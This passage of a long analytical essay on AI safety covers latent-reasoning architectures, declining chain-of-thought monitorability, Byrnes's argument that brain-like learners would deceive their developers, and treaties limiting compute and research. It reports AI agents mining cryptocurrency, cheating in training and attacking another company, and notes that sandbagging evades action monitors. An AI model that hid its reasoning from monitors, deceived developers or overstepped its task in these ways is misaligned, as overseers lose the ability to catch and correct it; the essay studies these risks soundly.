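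A spiking network such as SpikingBrain can still reason in words, and a probe could in principle read its spike counts like any other numbers. A brain-like reinforcement learner, which gets its abilities from rewards and keeps learning while people use it, would be the largest departure from current practice, but nobody has built one with general abilities.

| Design | Reasoning a monitor can read | Fit of existing interpretability tools | Test results stay valid |
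|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, CODI | no | good, but the vectors need decoding | yes |
| Recurrent depth | partly | partial | yes |
| Small recursive models | provisional answers only | largely untested | yes |
| Mamba, RWKV | yes | some tools work, others need redesign | yes |
| Diffusion language models | drafts, if the model keeps them as text | partial | yes |
| SpikingBrain | yes | partial | yes |
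| Brain-like learner | perhaps none | unknown | no, because it keeps learning |

The last column assumes that the developer stops training before release. Any of these designs could lose that property if the developer let it keep learning after release.

### Whether interpretability tools transfer

Early results for recurrent networks were encouraging. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three kinds of tool on two of these networks, Mamba and RWKV. One of these tools, steering, adds a vector to a model's internal numbers to make a behaviour more or less likely. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model and 0.2 in a comparable transformer. For several behaviours, including flattery and refusal, it had little or no effect. The researchers could also steer the recurrent networks through their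 fixed-size summaries, which transformers don't have.

Another tool, the tuned lens, translates the numbers at each layer into a guess about the next word. The guesses improved from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

The team also trained models to give wrong answers whenever a question mentioned Bob. They then trained probes only on questions that mentioned Alice, which the models answered truthfully. The probes could still identify the correct answers to Bob's questions from the models' internal numbers. They scored above 0.7 on harder questions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This matters for safety because such a probe might reveal that a model is giving an answer it has internally marked as false.

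*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, is more cautious and finds that many techniques don't apply directly to Mamba and RWKV. The two results are compatible because Paulo and colleagues mostly used tools that read the numbers passing from layer to layer, which both kinds of network have. It is harder to trace how one earlier word affected an answer when the model has merged all the earlier words into a single summary.

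The survey also describes a problem with mixture-of-experts models, which include Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V3. Researchers often change an internal number to see how it affects the output, but in these models the change may also alter which sub-networks run later, making it hard to separate the direct effect of the change from the effect of running different sub-networks. Successful versions of the established approach therefore already depart from the structure that some tools assume.

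The results conflict for models that reason in vectors. Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed this latent reasoning. On two logic tests, Coconut and CODI nearly always gave the same answer when the researchers cut it off, while models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. Meta's researchers had suggested that Coconut solves such problems by exploring many paths in parallel. But latent reasoning gave almost no advantage when one model learned from the same data to answer both with and without it, so the earlier gains probably came from training.

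The models did need their vectors for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the expected steps in the vectors for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model. They also developed a method that doesn't require the solution in advance. It proposes a step, changes the numbers in the problem, and checks whether the vectors change as they would if the model were using that step. It found a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. This is an important weakness because an overseer would most want to understand the incorrect answers.

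*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) similarly finds that the vectors in models with up to 8 billion weights represent meaningful steps and that researchers can steer them. By contrast, *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's vectors barely affects its answers, and calls the vectors placeholders. Disturbing the vectors would also have little effect if the model didn't need them for the task, so the results may differ partly because the papers tested different tasks.

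Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* that CODI's sequence of vectors tends to settle into a stable pattern, while Coconut's is unstable. A tool that works on one method may therefore need considerable changes before it works on the other.

All this evidence comes from small models, and Coconut and CODI learned from written solutions. Coconut's training replaces written steps with vectors one at a time, which encourages each vector to serve the same purpose as a sentence. Training a model to reason in vectors purely by reinforcement learning would do much less to encourage it to divide a problem into steps that people recognise. A developer trying to overtake the leader would probably prefer this approach, because copying human solutions limits what the model can discover.

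### Chain-of-thought monitoring in late 2026

The established approach may lose readable reasoning too. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned of four ways this could happen, only the last of which requires a different design. More reinforcement learning could make the text drift away from ordinary language. Developers could reward chains of thought for looking good. They could also do so indirectly, by rewarding answers that look good. New architectures could make it unnecessary for models to write out their reasoning.

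Some of these warnings are coming true. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its models had little control over what they wrote in their chains of thought, which it considered good news because such models would struggle to hide their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the GPT-6 Astra model that OpenAI released in September, describes a sharp increase in this control. When OpenAI told models to control how they wrote their reasoning, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of medium-length chains, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%.

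Astra can also reason more without writing its steps down. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes with no written reasoning. The commentary's author had expected five to nine minutes, based on Astra's general ability. AISI warned that its estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training.

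Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, but OpenAI attributes the decline in monitorability to the model's greater intelligence rather than its architecture. The commentary's author doubts that intelligence explains all of the decline, because it was larger than the earlier trend suggested. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published two months later, supports part of each view. Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and so can models with some architectural changes. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

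OpenAI's results can't show how much recurrent depth contributed to Astra's change, but AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a wider trend in which several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the models AISI tests before release. Monitors that read only a model's actions reportedly work better on Astra than on earlier models, so overseers still have some way to catch harmful acts. Problems that leave little trace in actions, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test, are harder to catch.

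A developer may be able to reverse some of the loss in monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's final output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and monitorability improved in all three. The method doesn't involve training the model against a monitor, a practice that could teach the model to hide its reasoning.

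This remedy requires a written chain of thought. For models without one, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a second model to translate the reasoning into words. A fluent translation could still be wrong, so the developer would need to test it, for example by changing the problem as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did. The roadmap also recommends measuring what a model can do without its chain of thought, to establish that it can't cause a catastrophe that way.

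### Byrnes's case that brain-like AI would be harder to align

Steven Byrnes expects brain-like AI to need very little compute, but he also thinks it would be much harder to align with the aims its developers intend. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes a reinforcement learner that builds a model of the world, makes plans, and learns from rewards which plans to prefer. He considers it closer to MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned to play board and video games, than to any language model.

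His argument starts with where an AI's abilities come from. In an example with numbers he largely made up, a language model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10^−50 before training and 0.1% after pretraining. Training on human preferences raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. Measured in factors of ten, pretraining accounts for 47 of about 49.5, or 95% of the improvement. If that is roughly right, language models get both most of their abilities and their helpful behaviour from imitating people, whose kindness is seldom part of a plan to betray someone.

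A brain-like learner would not automatically imitate people. It could watch people being kind and learn how kindness works without wanting to be kind. Pretending to be helpful would earn it the same reward as wanting to help while its developers were watching. Byrnes therefore expects such an AI to deceive its developers unless they find a reward that produces real concern for others.

Nobody yet knows how to write such a reward. If people penalise an AI when they notice it behaving badly, it can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by not getting caught. Language models have this problem too, but Byrnes argues that developers use rewards mainly to choose among behaviours the models have already learned from people. Rewards would shape everything a brain-like learner did.

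With continuous learning, an AI that was safe when its developers tested it could later acquire new ideas and aims. Using a weaker AI as a supervisor might not help much. If the stronger AI had spent six months developing a business, a supervisor that checked one decision in a thousand would lack the knowledge to judge those decisions. Byrnes concludes that spot checks would be hardly easier than redoing the whole project. This seems too strong, since auditors routinely find fraud in companies they couldn't run, though they do miss complicated schemes.

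Some recent incidents fit the argument. Alibaba attributed its agent's cryptocurrency mining to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that a training run had rewarded cheating before the Hugging Face attack. These cases show that rewards can produce bad behaviour in language models, which also learn from human text, but they can't show how a brain-like learner would behave, because none exists.

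Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Programmers would choose the reward directly, whereas evolution could shape human motives only through genes. He thinks the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and in part of his research he is trying to work out what those lines are. But a developer racing to overtake the leader would probably not wait for the answer.

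### Replies to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, replied that many existing techniques should carry over to a system like MuZero, including interpretability, training on human preferences, and safeguards that assume an AI may be untrustworthy. He expects developers to use language models as components of any such system. He also expects weaker versions to come first, so researchers could study them before a dangerous one existed. A covert project might have those weaker versions, but outside researchers could not examine them.

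Some evidence suggests that interpretability can work on AI trained without human text. In 2022 McGrath and colleagues examined AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Using probes, they found many human chess concepts in its internal numbers, such as whether a side could capture the opposing queen. But chess is a narrow domain with fixed rules, and recognising a concept in a network is much easier than establishing what an AI with general abilities is trying to achieve.

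Another objection is that Byrnes describes only one of many possible designs. Developers could build a learner that imitated people as well as seeking reward, or one that had to write down its plans before acting. Some designs might be easier to inspect than a language model. Byrnes thinks a good reward function would look like readable code, which would at least let reviewers see what the system was learning to pursue. They would still have to predict what a capable learner would do to obtain the reward, which isn't easy even with readable code.

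Language models, the established approach, are also poorly understood. Korbak and colleagues wrote that researchers would need further breakthroughs before they could rely on interpretability to oversee language-model agents. Byrnes doesn't recommend language models as a safe alternative either. He thinks that if they ever reached human-level general intelligence, it would be because developers had used more reinforcement learning and let the models learn continuously. Those changes would remove the features that he believes make today's models relatively safe. On his view, a developer that abandoned language models would give up less safety than a comparison with today's models suggests.

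## How a discovery would spread and which rules could limit it

A small developer that finds a better learning method has an advantage only until its rivals learn the method too. If the leader is one of them, it can run the method on hundreds of times as many chips. How quickly methods spread therefore affects who benefits from a discovery and which rules could contain its dangers.

### How an algorithm gets out

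Researchers have mostly spread algorithms by publishing them. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five itself, and that count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. A start-up has reasons to publish, since papers attract recruits and investors, but a covert project has no reason to do so.

Researchers sometimes choose to keep their discoveries secret. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), physicists rather than generals began nuclear secrecy, and Leo Szilard was perhaps the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940.

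Ideas also spread when staff change employers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. With so few experts, a single person who leaves can take an important idea to a competitor. The leader can offer a small developer's staff more money and far more chips, or buy the whole company, as Google did with the AlexNet team. The small developer's investors may have been hoping for such a sale.

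Spies could steal an algorithm more easily than a model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to protect. He also doubts that AI companies' security could stop a well-resourced state. A start-up with a few dozen employees would probably be easier to steal from than a large company, though spies would first have to know that a covert project exists.

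Rivals may also find the method themselves. OpenAI released its first model with long written reasoning in September 2024 without publishing the training method. About four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its own method. Competitors who see a working product learn that a solution exists and roughly what it does, which narrows their search. But written reasoning was a fairly small step from existing models, so a brain-like algorithm might take much longer to rediscover.

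### Who would benefit

Suppose the new method needs a year of training on the small developer's chips, and the leader has 400 times as many chips. The leader could do the same training in about nine days with a tenth of its chips, if the work divides well among them. If the leader's engineers first needed three months to learn the method, the small developer would finish first only if it kept the method secret for almost nine months of that year. The leader would have a further advantage if the method worked better at larger scale.

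The leader would then be running a poorly understood method at a scale nobody had tried. It would have more safety researchers than the small developer, but they would have built most of their tests and monitors for language models. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, imagines a similar case in which researchers make progress on continual learning. This would let a model learn on the job from little data, which would undermine safety tests done before release. The discovery would also be very valuable to any covert project.

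A leader could decide not to use such a method, but that restraint may not last long once the method proves useful. *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay by a METR staff member on Planned Obsolescence, reports that when METR reviewed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in early 2026, all four said they did not use architectures that let models think in vectors instead of English. Later that year OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which still reasons in words but uses a small amount of recurrent depth.

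Steven Byrnes expects the benefits to spread much more widely, to tens of thousands of actors around the world. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that governments would therefore be only slightly better off if they knew where every giant data center was and what code it ran.

Byrnes's critics expect the first version to need far more chips than he predicts, but his forecast could still come true later. If the first version took 10,000 chips and the method's efficiency tripled every year, a single chip would be enough after a little over eight years. The leader would have the method almost to itself at first, and the tens of thousands of actors Byrnes expects would be able to use it later.

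### What counting chips misses

Monitoring large data centers looks affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new site. Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100.

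Many important experiments need fewer chips than that. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less than eight H100s' worth of hardware. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable and knows of no technique that could reliably find them all.

Chip monitoring is more useful once researchers need to test their ideas on bigger clusters. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to learn which are worth pursuing. A hidden laboratory might try to borrow time on a monitored cluster. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors, or software working for them, check the code of training runs on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. These checks wouldn't stop a project that has a large hidden data center.

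A fixed limit on chips also becomes weaker over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after about two and a half years one H100 can do work that would have needed 16 at the start. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways around a limit on training compute. Developers can train a model on another model's outputs, use more compute when running a model, or fine-tune an existing one, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining.

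### The transparency options in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* compares four ways to handle research under a treaty between the United States and China. It recommends total research transparency, in which the public could see nearly all code, experiments and documentation from frontier projects. Model weights and some training data would stay inside the research data centers, where even the developers' staff could not view them directly. Anyone could rent compute there and run experiments on unfinished models. Separate data centers would run only approved models for customers.

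To protect the weights, the operators would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second and publish a copy of everything that left. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need about a month to copy a model the size of Kimi K3, stored at one byte per weight. The limit would not protect a new algorithm, because its code could be sent out in seconds.

Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site but go home afterwards. Auditors from both countries would see enough to check compliance, and either side could remove sensitive details from their reports before release. The forecasters expect most leaks to come from researchers, who could remember what they saw.

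A measure called algorithmic security would close that route by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communication with the outside. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors almost completely. The remaining option is to ban AI research that needs a lot of compute, as the countries in the scenario do for about six months in 2029.

| Option | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | Covert project's gain if approved projects become 100 times as efficient |
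|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | about 67% | 22-fold |
| Filtered transparency | about 47% | 9-fold |
| Algorithmic security | about 14% | 2-fold |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | no estimate | – |

The percentages are very rough guesses by forecasters who acknowledge that they are not security experts. The last column applies each percentage on a logarithmic scale because gains in efficiency multiply, so 67% of a 100-fold gain is 100^0.67, or about 22-fold. Limiting what approved projects discover can also offer protection, as secrecy can. On the same assumption, if approved projects became 10 times as efficient instead of 100, a covert project would gain only about 5-fold under total transparency.

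The plan's main defence is control of chips, because inspectors can find chips and switch them off, while nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. The forecasters therefore want most progress to come from larger training runs. Among algorithmic improvements, they prefer those that are hard to copy, such as huge collections of training tasks, software designed for particular hardware, and methods that help only at large scale.

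They also argue that openness would remove a motive for dangerous research. A company might pursue latent reasoning today because it fears a competitor will do so first. If everyone could see and copy the result at once, the company would make its models harder to monitor without gaining a lasting advantage.

This argument doesn't apply to covert projects, and it may be too optimistic even for approved companies. One reader discussing the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* objected that a company could still profit from being first. Another reported that one of the forecasters, in a podcast interview, found a related objection compelling. The objection was that researchers like to publish, so openness could make them more eager to find new algorithms. The forecaster reportedly agreed that slowing algorithmic progress would depend mostly on regulation, not on transparency alone.

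Regulators might struggle with that task. A sceptical reader imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset that also happens to make its models smarter. By the time American officials have raised this with Indian officials, European and American companies have copied the technique. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two in this way, and was more confident that they could control chips and chip factories.

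Adding compute also has a drawback. Larsen reports that Tom Davidson of Forethought compares the extra chips to dry tinder, because developers could quickly turn them to unrestricted AI research if the treaty collapsed. A new method discovered by then could spread to far more hardware than exists today. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* suggested limiting the supply of chips instead, which would slow the improvement of algorithms and might gain 15 to 30 years. *Additional Research for Plan A* includes a similar suggestion, on the grounds that limits on compute are easier to enforce.

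But a scarcity of chips would also make a hidden stock of them more valuable. One of the forecasters pointed out that a covert project with 100,000 chips might gain a decisive advantage if the world had dismantled its monitored data centers, but would gain little if many of them were still running.

### The agreement proposed by MIRI researchers

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until developers know how to build it safely. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, would limit research as well as compute, possibly for decades.

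| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | allowed without approval | up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | needs approval and may use only listed techniques | a week to two years |
| More than 10^24 operations | banned | more than two years |
| Further training of an older model, more than 10^23 operations | banned | more than 10 weeks |

Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100 equivalents at a declared, monitored site. The limit is meant to make secretly exceeding 10^24 operations impractically slow. It would hardly hinder the invention of algorithms, since 16 H100s could repeat all the published experiments behind the transformer in under two hours.

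For that reason, the draft also restricts research into:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop;
- training that works across scattered, unmonitored sites or evades the limits on operations;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

An international technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody in a member country could fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The body could extend the restrictions beyond today's machine learning, and Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms as candidates. They warn that banning only machine learning could encourage researchers to develop something outside the legal definition.

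The rules are less clear about a system like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the software around a language model. The draft's definition of frontier methods excludes techniques that leave a model's weights unchanged, but the commentary says a ban should include better algorithms for running models.

The exemptions are broad. People could keep using existing models, and researchers could develop AI for specific purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body could also approve larger training runs for uses it considered safe, including self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

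Verification would depend heavily on people. Officials would interview AI researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. If the United States and China agreed that a site looked suspicious, its host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Because both would have to agree, either could block an inspection on its own territory, so each would also rely on its own intelligence services.

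Scher later compared 28 ways to check compliance with research restrictions. He considers whistleblowers and intelligence work the best ways to find covert projects, and automated code review among the best for checking known organisations. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially if AI systems can do the research. A hidden project would then need chips but few human experts, so fewer people could report it or be interviewed.

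Scher guesses that a ban with criminal penalties would cut research effort on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress depends on effort raised to the power 0.6, as in the earlier example of automated research, progress would continue at 6% to 25% of its former speed. Even with some research continuing despite the ban, one H100 would then take 10 to 40 years, instead of two and a half, to match what 16 H100s can do at the start.

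Researchers might move to a country outside the agreement. Under MIRI's proposal, the duty not to assist banned research would still apply to people and companies abroad, so researchers who continued the work there would risk arrest. MIRI also proposes funding safer work for former AI developers. The International Science and Technology Center did something similar from 1994, when it began giving former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful employment. MIRI expects that a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage in compute. A breakthrough like the one Byrnes expects could greatly shorten that time.

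### The dispute over publication

Some critics of *AI 2040* would go further than filtered transparency and punish researchers who share new learning algorithms. One argued in the discussion of the plan that most progress has come from researchers giving their ideas away, as Google did with the transformer. The United States has long restricted publication about nuclear weapons and military radar, so the critic thinks similar rules could work for AI and would give access only to researchers with security clearance.

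American law on nuclear secrets offers an uncertain model for restricting AI research. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests a similar classification for sensitive AI research. Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has never decided whether the nuclear rule violates freedom of speech. The Court might have decided this after the government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case. AI research would also be harder to classify than bomb design, because the same mathematics has many harmless uses and many people already know it.

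Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He and his colleagues argue that unrestricted development threatens freedom more, because it could give a handful of people control of superintelligence.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether an AI system is safe. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the METR employee's experience of this. METR had to show in advance how each question to the companies related to the risk of losing control of AI, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss everything the companies had disclosed. Once the group could consult others, they raised considerations it had missed.

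Full openness would solve many of these problems, but the forecasters acknowledge that it would destroy valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. They add that companies required to publish every result might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests for misbehaviour.

A compromise is to publish evidence about safety without publishing everything that helps others build the system. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for this purpose, and stricter standards of evidence for claims that affect the release of a system. The compromise should work reasonably well when the evidence is test results, but less well for a new learning algorithm, because outsiders might need to study the algorithm to know whether the tests are informative.

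Another weakness of secrecy between two governments is that either could break the agreement covertly. If American and Chinese officials supervised each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient route to superintelligence, and either could use it in secret. The critic who favours restrictions accepts this but thinks any delay is worth having.

### Whether limits push developers towards new methods

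Limits on compute could make the problem worse by encouraging developers to look for methods that need little of it. Barnett considers it plausible that strict caps would shift research toward such methods, but his study doesn't model how researchers would respond. Byrnes sees a similar risk in campaigns against language models. Researchers working on alternatives can present themselves as the campaigners' allies, though Byrnes considers their work the most dangerous kind.

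There is very little direct evidence on whether limits on compute push developers toward unproven methods, because no treaty has ever capped the compute used to train AI. The closest test is the American export controls on China. The leading Chinese companies have kept to language models under those controls, which is evidence against moderate limits having a strong effect. A strict treaty could have a stronger effect because it would make following the leader much harder.

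The effect also depends on how much research continues. Suppose 5% of AI research effort now goes into unproven methods, and limits on chips alone reduce total effort by a fifth but raise that share to 20%. Effort on unproven methods would then rise from 5% to 16% of today's total. If the treaty also restricted research and cut total effort to a tenth of today's level, with the same 20% share, effort on unproven methods would fall to 2% of today's total. The objection is therefore much stronger against limits on compute alone than against an agreement like MIRI's, provided governments can enforce the research restrictions. Covert projects would be the hardest to restrict and would have the strongest reasons to switch to unproven methods, and nobody has measured how they would respond.

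## More dangerous, or only less likely to succeed

If limits on compute push some developers towards unproven methods, the effect on safety depends on how much risk each attempt carries. A developer might reach a dangerous level of capability and then lose control of its AI or misuse it. It might also fall short of that level and do great damage anyway. Let p be the chance that the developer reaches dangerous capability, h the chance of catastrophe if it does, and a the chance that a failed attempt still causes one. The risk of the attempt is

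R = p·h + (1 − p)·a.

A catastrophe here means something like a permanent loss of human control over AI, or a disaster that kills millions of people. The attack on Hugging Face was far less severe.

The figures in this table are illustrative and assume that failed attempts are harmless, so a is 0.

| Attempt | p | h | Risk (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, established approach | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Far-behind developer, unproven approach | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
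| Far-behind developer, established approach | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |

### What to compare an attempt with

On these figures, the far-behind developer's attempt with an unproven method is less dangerous than the leader's ordinary work, but 60 times as dangerous as the attempt it replaces. Comparing it with the leader's work helps show where most of the danger lies. But a government asking whether a limit on chips would backfire should compare the attempt with what the same developer would otherwise have done, because the leader's work continues either way.

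A developer that switches methods to improve its odds will usually become more dangerous, because switching raises p and the risk can then fall only if h falls by a larger factor. Unproven methods can be less likely to succeed than the leader's method and still be more likely to succeed than the developer's own alternative. But developers may misjudge their odds, and a switch may lower p instead. If h triples, as in the table, the switch makes the developer less dangerous when p falls to less than a third of its previous value.

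The factor of 60 also depends on a very low p for the established approach. Such a low value fits a covert project or a small start-up, but not a company like Moonshot, which matches the leader's published scores within months. If a close follower had an 8% chance of reaching dangerous capability with the established approach, its risk would be 1.6%. Switching to the unproven method in the table would then slightly reduce that risk, because the company would probably fail.

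### Published estimates

Published estimates of h mostly concern leading developers that use something like today's methods. Gan takes his estimates from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which three companies advance from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this advance takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40%. Gan describes these figures as judgments rather than measurements.

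Some other estimates are lower. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan in *AI 2040*, according to Rodriguez and Cox. *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, an older talk, gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover, down from the speaker's much higher earlier estimate. But a participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario gave a 98% chance of extinction or loss of control if the major laboratories continue as they do now. The same person gave a 95% chance of human extinction within three years if the American and Chinese governments alone had an extremely efficient algorithm.

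Surveys are less useful because they don't ask about particular developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. In the same survey, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did then.

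None of these sources estimates h for an established and an unproven method used by similar developers. The 60% in the table is therefore a guess, but Gan's model gives some idea of what would justify it. He separates the danger of using a model, which accumulates with time, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which accumulates with each gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. In his calibration, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

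Suppose h is 20% for a developer that can use everything it knows about safety. If it switched to a method that made a year's worth of that knowledge useless, h would rise to about 47%. Losing 16 months' worth would raise it to 60%. Researchers have studied the safety of language models for much longer than 16 months, so 60% is not an extreme assumption. However, some of their knowledge would still apply to a new method, and Gan chose the rate at which research reduces danger to fit the forecasters' 40%.

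Gan assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, so a developer with few chips could at least use its extra time to learn. A covert project that took ten years could understand its method fairly well by the end if it spent that time studying it.

### Whether successful methods would be the most dangerous

A method's chance of success, p, and its danger if it succeeds, h, may rise together. Suppose an unproven method has a 90% chance of being weak, with p at 1% and h at 30%, and a 10% chance of being strong, with p at 11% and h at 90%. The overall chance of success is 2%, and the overall risk is 1.26%. Multiplying 2% by the average h of 36% would give only 0.72%, because more than half of the successes come from the strong version, where h is higher. An estimate of h should therefore describe the methods that would succeed, which may differ a lot from the typical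 method that researchers try.

Steven Byrnes argues that the feature that would let brain-like AI surpass people would also make it harder to align, which is a reason to expect such a connection. He also expects the method to go from looking irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most about two years, and thinks this might happen within a single training run. Researchers would then have little chance to study weaker versions.

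Careless developers could create the same connection with any method. Rendall and colleagues argue that building human-level AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so developers who ignore safety may finish first. A shortage of compute would strengthen this effect, since safety tests use chips. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is only weak evidence that falling behind by itself makes people less careful.

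However, a new method could also be safer than language models. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan, the best outcome of a long pause would be a more mathematical kind of AI that researchers could prove to be aligned. A developer might choose such a method because it needs less compute or is easier to check. Unfamiliarity raises h only until researchers understand the method, but a design whose aims are hard to see could remain dangerous for much longer.

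### When failed attempts do harm

A failed attempt can do harm while it is running. OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test, and an open-weight model can already power a computer virus that spreads without human control, as Clark reports. A project could also provoke a war without producing a dangerous AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that China or the United States would attack the other over what looks like harmless research, but think an attack would be more likely if one saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

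Even a small chance of catastrophe from failure changes the comparison, because most attempts fail.

| Attempt | Risk if a = 0 | Risk if a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, established approach | 2% | 2.9% |
| Far-behind developer, unproven approach | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Far-behind developer, established approach | 0.02% | 1.0% |

If a is 1% for every method, the unproven approach is only about twice as dangerous as the attempt it replaces, rather than 60 times as dangerous. The number of developers who try would then matter more than their choice of method. If a is higher for the unproven approach than for the established one, the gap in danger widens again.

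Nobody has estimated *a*, and past projects put only a loose upper limit on it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that counted 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. None has caused a catastrophe. If all 72 had failed and each had carried the same independent risk, that record would still be compatible with an *a* as high as 4% at the 95% confidence level. The true value for those projects was probably far lower, since most had weak systems. Failed projects that use today's models could do more damage.

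### Several attempts

If a were 0 and ten developers each made an independent attempt with the unproven method, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 11%. With the established approach, the chance across ten attempts would be 0.2%.

The attempts probably wouldn't be independent, especially if the developers copied the same published idea. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method can work at all, and each developer then has a 20% chance of making it work. Each developer's overall chance of success is still 2%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is lower than if the attempts were independent.

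| What the ten attempts share | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11% |
| Whether the method can work | 7.2% |
| Whether it can work, and whether success leads to catastrophe | 5.4% |
| Every outcome | 1.2% |

Ten attempts are therefore several times as dangerous as one, unless they would nearly always succeed or fail together. They are less dangerous if all ten use the same method than if each uses a different one, and safety researchers would have only one method to study.

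More developers also mean more chances for a bad judgment. When any one actor can go ahead alone, the least cautious one decides the outcome, which Rendall and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers know how to build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one will build it. Gan finds a similar problem among the leaders. In his calibrated examples, total risk rises as companies join the race, even when each devotes less of its compute to capability research.

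### Whether the leader could contain the result

A dangerous AI in a small laboratory is less likely to cause a catastrophe if the rest of the world can stop it. If the leader's systems could stop half of the potential catastrophes from the unproven method, the risk in the first table would fall from 1.2% to 0.6%.

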